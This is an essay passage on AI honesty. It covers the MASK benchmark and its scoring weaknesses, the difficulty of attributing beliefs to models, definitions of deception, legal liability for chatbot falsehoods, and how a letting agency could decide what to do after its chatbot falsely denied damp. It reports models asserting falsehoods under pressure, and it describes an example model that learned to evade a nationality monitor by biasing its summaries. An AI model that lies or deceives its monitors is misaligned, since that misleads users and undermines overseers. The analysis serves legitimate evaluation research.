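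Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be right more often (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When the researchers later asked GPT-4o about its answers without pressuring it, its reports of having lied matched the test results 83.6 per cent of the time.

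Some of the fall in honesty could come from the scoring. Larger models gave consistent neutral answers more often, so they had more chances to count as lying. Ren and colleagues avoid this in some of their analyses by leaving out the cases without a consistent belief. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models. Most still fitted the old trend, but two were much more honest than it predicts.

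Honesty scores published in 2026 vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45 per cent for the coding model it assesses and 88.3 per cent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic's April summary of results, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, gives 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

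A model with a high MASK score may still be good at deceiving people. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won a game as the impostor. It found no significant relationship (r = −0.16, p = 0.61), though a sample of 12 is too small to rule one out.

### What MASK assumes about belief and assertion

Ren and colleagues accept that, under their definition, a model that believes nothing cannot lie. They leave open whether models believe things as humans do, and in their test they treat consistent answers as beliefs. This gives a definite verdict in every case, but the verdict depends on the number of questions. With ten related questions instead of two, more models would answer inconsistently and fewer would count as liars.

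Scale Labs notes on its leaderboard page for the *MASK* benchmark that a model's honesty score rises when its beliefs are unclear. The score is 1 − P(lie), and a model without a consistent belief cannot be counted as lying. Suppose a program answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. Its three direct answers agree with probability 1/4, and its two related answers both fit them with probability 1/4, so it appears to have a belief in 1/16 of cases. Its statement under pressure contradicts that belief half the time. It is therefore counted as lying in 1/32 of cases and gets an honesty score of about 97 per cent. Nobody would call such a program honest, so evaluations should report separately how often a model told the truth, evaded the question or had no clear belief.

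The test also assumes that a model keeps the same belief from the neutral conversation to the one with pressure. For 274 of the public cases, the testers skip the neutral questions because the pressure prompt states the facts, and they assume that the model believes them. The letting agency's model is in a similar position, since it had the damp records in front of it. The testers try to design situations that give the model an intention to mislead, rather than checking whether it has one.

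It can also be unclear whether the model asserted anything. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports on a program that judges other models' answers. In the part of the MASK benchmark where a user asks a model to continue a draft, the program reported 13 lies that the benchmark's own judge did not count as lies. In 11 of these, the draft already stated the falsehood, and the judge ruled that the model had not committed itself to it. One such draft said that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. It is similarly unclear whether a ghostwriter who finishes a politician's speech asserts what the speech says.

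xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports results on a modified version of MASK, in which obvious role-play no longer counts as lying. Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67 per cent of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90 per cent. A year earlier, xAI had reported 71.9 per cent for Grok Code Fast 1 on MASK. These are different models, so the new grading need not explain the whole difference, but the figures are not comparable.

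### Why it is hard to say what a model believes

Smith and colleagues argue that beliefs are hard to attribute to current language models, and that in the worst case the evidence may not determine what a model believes. They adopt Dennett's predictive test for belief and give three reasons why it works less well for models than for animals.

- *Models' beliefs depend heavily on context.* A new instruction may change a model's belief, start a role-play or give the model a reason to lie, and these can all produce the same words. In one MASK case, a secret service agent has to tell the president whether some documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered falsely that they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story.
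- *Nobody knows what models want.* We can usually guess that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out what it believes from what it does. With a model, we have to guess its goals and its beliefs together, and many combinations fit the same behaviour.
- *A chatbot's only actions are its words.* We can catch a man in a lie when he does something that contradicts what he says. If a chatbot says two contradictory things, it is unclear which of them expresses its belief.

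Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether MASK's prompts looked like prompts from real use. Most models found most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real users. This is only suggestive, because a model might not consider whether a prompt is realistic until someone asks.

The last of the three difficulties is the easiest to reduce. If the letting agency's model could also book repairs, and it ordered a damp survey of the flat on the day it told the woman there had never been any damp, we would have much better evidence of what it believed. But if the model is a borderline believer, there is no fact about what it believed for the evidence to reveal, and even a complete record of its actions would not settle whether it lied.

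### Deception without belief

One way to avoid the problem is to accuse the model of deception and define deception without mentioning the deceiver's beliefs. On the broadest definition in the encyclopedia, from Chisholm and Feehan, anyone who causes another person to have a false belief, even by accident, deceives that person. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. On this definition Steffi has deceived him, which seems much too harsh.

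A 2024 survey by Peter Park and colleagues defines deception by AI more narrowly, as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Steffi's slip is not systematic, so it doesn't count. The letting agency's model does deceive people if it regularly denies that flats have had damp and these denials help to let them.

We can read "in order to" as a claim about why the behaviour exists, which doesn't require the deceiver to have goals. A stick insect looks like a twig because this helped its ancestors escape predators, and that is true even if the insect has no beliefs. Smith and colleagues describe a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Its training rewarded bias against some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of those nationalities more critically, which the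 monitor did not detect. On this reading, the model deceived the monitor whether it had a plan or only a reflex, provided that the monitor can be misled.

A definition like this covers much of what matters in practice. The woman still formed a false belief and lost money. Other customers will probably suffer similarly unless someone changes the model, and testers can measure how often it happens. The definition is vague, because "systematically" has no exact boundary, but its unclear cases do not depend on whether the model has beliefs.

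This definition of deception doesn't distinguish a poker player who bluffs from an opossum that plays dead by instinct. The poker player would act differently if he thought his opponent would react differently, so he may find new ways to mislead when the old ones fail. Smith and colleagues worry about AI systems that could do this to their own developers. The definition also leaves out betrayal. Several philosophers think lying is special because the liar invites someone's trust and then breaks it. Calling the model deceptive in the same sense as a stick insect does not by itself give us a reason to blame it.

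### Blame and liability

Blaming the model would mean holding that it did wrong and deserves resentment or punishment. Philosophers usually think that an agent is blameworthy only if it knows or could know what it is doing, controls what it does, and can respond to moral reasons. If it is indeterminate whether the model knew that its statement was false, then whether the model is to blame may also be indeterminate. But a one-year-old or a dog may have many beliefs without being blameworthy for anything. If the model clearly cannot respond to moral reasons, it is clearly not to blame, even though it is a borderline believer.

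A court can decide whether the agency is liable before anyone settles whether the chatbot believed what it said. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer, Jake Moffatt, because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Neither question depends on whether the chatbot believed anything. By the same reasoning, the woman could recover her £2,000 from the letting agency.

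Fraud depends on somebody's state of mind, but that somebody can be a human. If a manager instructed the model to deny any damp, he used it to lie, as he might have used a letter. In a 2020 case about cryptocurrency trades between computer programs, Singapore's highest court decided whether one side knew of a mistake by looking at what the programmer knew. That was easier than it would be with a language model, because those programs did exactly what their rules specified, whereas nobody writes a language model's answers in advance.

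Even if everyone at the agency and at the model's developer took reasonable care, the law could still make the agency or the developer pay. In many places, a dog's owner is liable when it bites someone, even if the owner wasn't careless, and the court doesn't have to determine the dog's state of mind. Lawmakers can decide who should bear such losses by asking who profits from the system and who can best prevent the harm.

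### Exact lines in law

When a rule does depend on something vague, lawmakers often substitute something exact. Children come to understand right and wrong gradually, but the age of criminal responsibility is 10 in England and Wales, 12 in Scotland and 14 in Germany. Police can charge an 11-year-old with theft in Carlisle, but not a few miles away in Scotland. Each country has chosen a birthday on which criminal responsibility begins, so the difference doesn't mean that either is mistaken about when children begin to understand theft.

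Until 1998, English law also had an intermediate category for children aged 10 to 13. To convict one of them, prosecutors had to prove that the child knew the act was seriously wrong. This was fairer to children who developed slowly, but it required a separate inquiry in each case, and the category still needed exact ages for its start and end.

Lawmakers could draw a similar line for AI systems without deciding where belief begins. But age is easy to check and hard to fake, and no measure of belief in models is yet both. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* discusses one such line, a limit of 50 per cent dishonesty on the MASK benchmark, which xAI set in 2025. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for coding, not as a general assistant. An exact line is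 useful only if crossing it has consequences and the people it binds cannot move it by changing how they grade the test.

### Acting when there is no answer

Sometimes a decision does depend on whether the model lied. Suppose the letting agency has promised its tenants that it will permanently withdraw any system that lies to them. The agency can withdraw the model, suspend it for six months or keep it. The table gives the harm from each option in invented units, counting a broken promise as a harm. It assumes that the model's statement is a lie under half of the admissible standards.

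| Option | If it lied | If it did not lie | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Suspend it | 50 | 15 | 32.5 |
| Keep it | 100 | 0 | 50 |

One proposal is to weight each outcome by the share of standards on which it occurs and choose the option with the lowest average loss, which here is suspension. The shares are somewhat arbitrary, but that matters less here because suspension is still the best option as long as the statement is a lie on between about 23 and 71 per cent of the standards. An epistemicist could use the same table, treating the shares as probabilities.

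J. Robert G. Williams makes a different proposal in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014). When it is indeterminate what an action would lead to, he thinks a rational person arbitrarily settles the question one way, does what is best on that basis, and sticks to that answer in later decisions. The agency could treat the statement as a lie and withdraw the model, or treat it as not a lie and keep the model. It should not suspend the model, since suspension is not the best option in either case. If the agency kept the model on the grounds that the model did not lie, it could not later demand its money back from the developer on the grounds that the model did. This consistency is attractive, but the proposal lets the agency interpret its own promise in whichever way suits it better, and the tenants could fairly object.

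Tom Dougherty's work suggests a way to meet their objection. In *Vague Value* (2014), he discusses how many strangers' lives someone may sacrifice to save a friend. Sacrificing a few may be permissible and sacrificing very many is not, but no exact number seems to mark the limit. In a 2016 paper, he argues that people can resolve some moral indeterminacy by making promises, giving up claims and following shared conventions. The agency and its tenants could agree that "lie" will cover any future statement to a tenant that contradicts the agency's own records. If the model denied the damp again, the agency would have to withdraw it. For the statement the model has already made, the woman could accept suspension and release the agency from the rest of its promise. Such an agreement can settle what the agency and its tenants owe one another, but not whether it would be fair to blame the model.
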